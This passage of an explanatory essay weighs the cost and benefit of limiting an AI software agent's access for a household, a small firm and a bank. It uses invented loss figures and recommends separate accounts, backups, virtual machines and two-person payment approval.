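The totals depend on the numbers chosen, but with any numbers, narrowing access cannot raise the worst possible damage from any kind of failure, and usually lowers it, because anything a failing tool can do with a few permissions it could also do with those permissions and more. A check lowers only the probability of the failures it can detect, and only if the user acts on the result. It also leaves the largest possible loss at $20,000, which matters to a household that could not recover from it. Expected loss does not reflect this, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 the same as a certain loss of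 $200.

This argument assumes that the limits hold. If the vendor's own program enforces them, a dishonest or compromised vendor can switch them off. The damage in the first two rows then returns to $20,000, and the expected loss with narrow access rises from $102 to $300. The operating system or the mail service should therefore enforce the limits wherever possible.

Narrow access also takes time. If moving files and answering requests takes ten minutes a week, that is nearly nine hours a year, or about $260 at $30 an hour. In this example the limits save $618, so they are worth the trouble. A user with nothing valuable on the computer might reasonably decide otherwise.

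The probabilities are the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. Nobody has good figures for how often a vendor turns dishonest, and clean test runs cannot rule out rare failures, as the 3/*n* bound shows. The damage is easier to estimate because users can look at what is in the folder or account.

### A household, a small firm and a bank

Suppose a failure would cost a small firm 20 times as much as it would cost the household, and a bank 5,000 times as much, with the same probabilities. These multiples are also invented, and a bank would attract more attackers.

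| | Full access, no checks | Narrow access, no checks | Further saving from checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $720 | $102 | $33 |
| Small firm | $14,400 | $2,040 | $660 |
| Bank | $3,600,000 | $510,000 | $165,000 |

All three should first limit the agent's access, but they differ in how much further checking is worth paying for. At $30 an hour, $33 a year pays for about an hour of the household's time, so it should rely on automatic checks. It can give the agent access to only one folder, keep a backup on a drive that is normally unplugged, and use a browser profile with no bank login or saved card.

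A household can't do much about the agent's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo note that a company dealing with a consumer's agent has little control over that identity and may not be able to tell the agent from a person. If the agent orders the wrong television, the shop may record it as the customer's own purchase.

A firm of 20 people can limit an agent's access with the office software it already has. An administrator can create an account for the agent, share only the folders it needs, and give it a separate mailbox for invoices instead of an employee's whole inbox. The administrator can usually also control which outside programs staff may connect to company mail. A saving of $660 covers a day or two of work, which is enough to read the vendor's security documents and try the agent on copies of real files, but not to commission an audit.

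The bank can afford specialists to test each version before staff get it. It can run the agent on a virtual machine instead of on employees' laptops, and put its own policy engine between the agent and the bank's systems. It also needs records that prove who authorised each payment, so it can't accept an agent that uses an employee's login, however well the agent works.

A bank also has to consider simultaneous failures. If 5,000 employees use the same agent, one bad update or one malicious email sent to all of them could affect thousands of machines on the same morning, as the CrowdStrike update did. If the agents have their own identities, the bank can cut them all off while its staff keep working, though this does not prevent the failure itself. The bank could also let the agent prepare payments but require two employees to release them with their own credentials.
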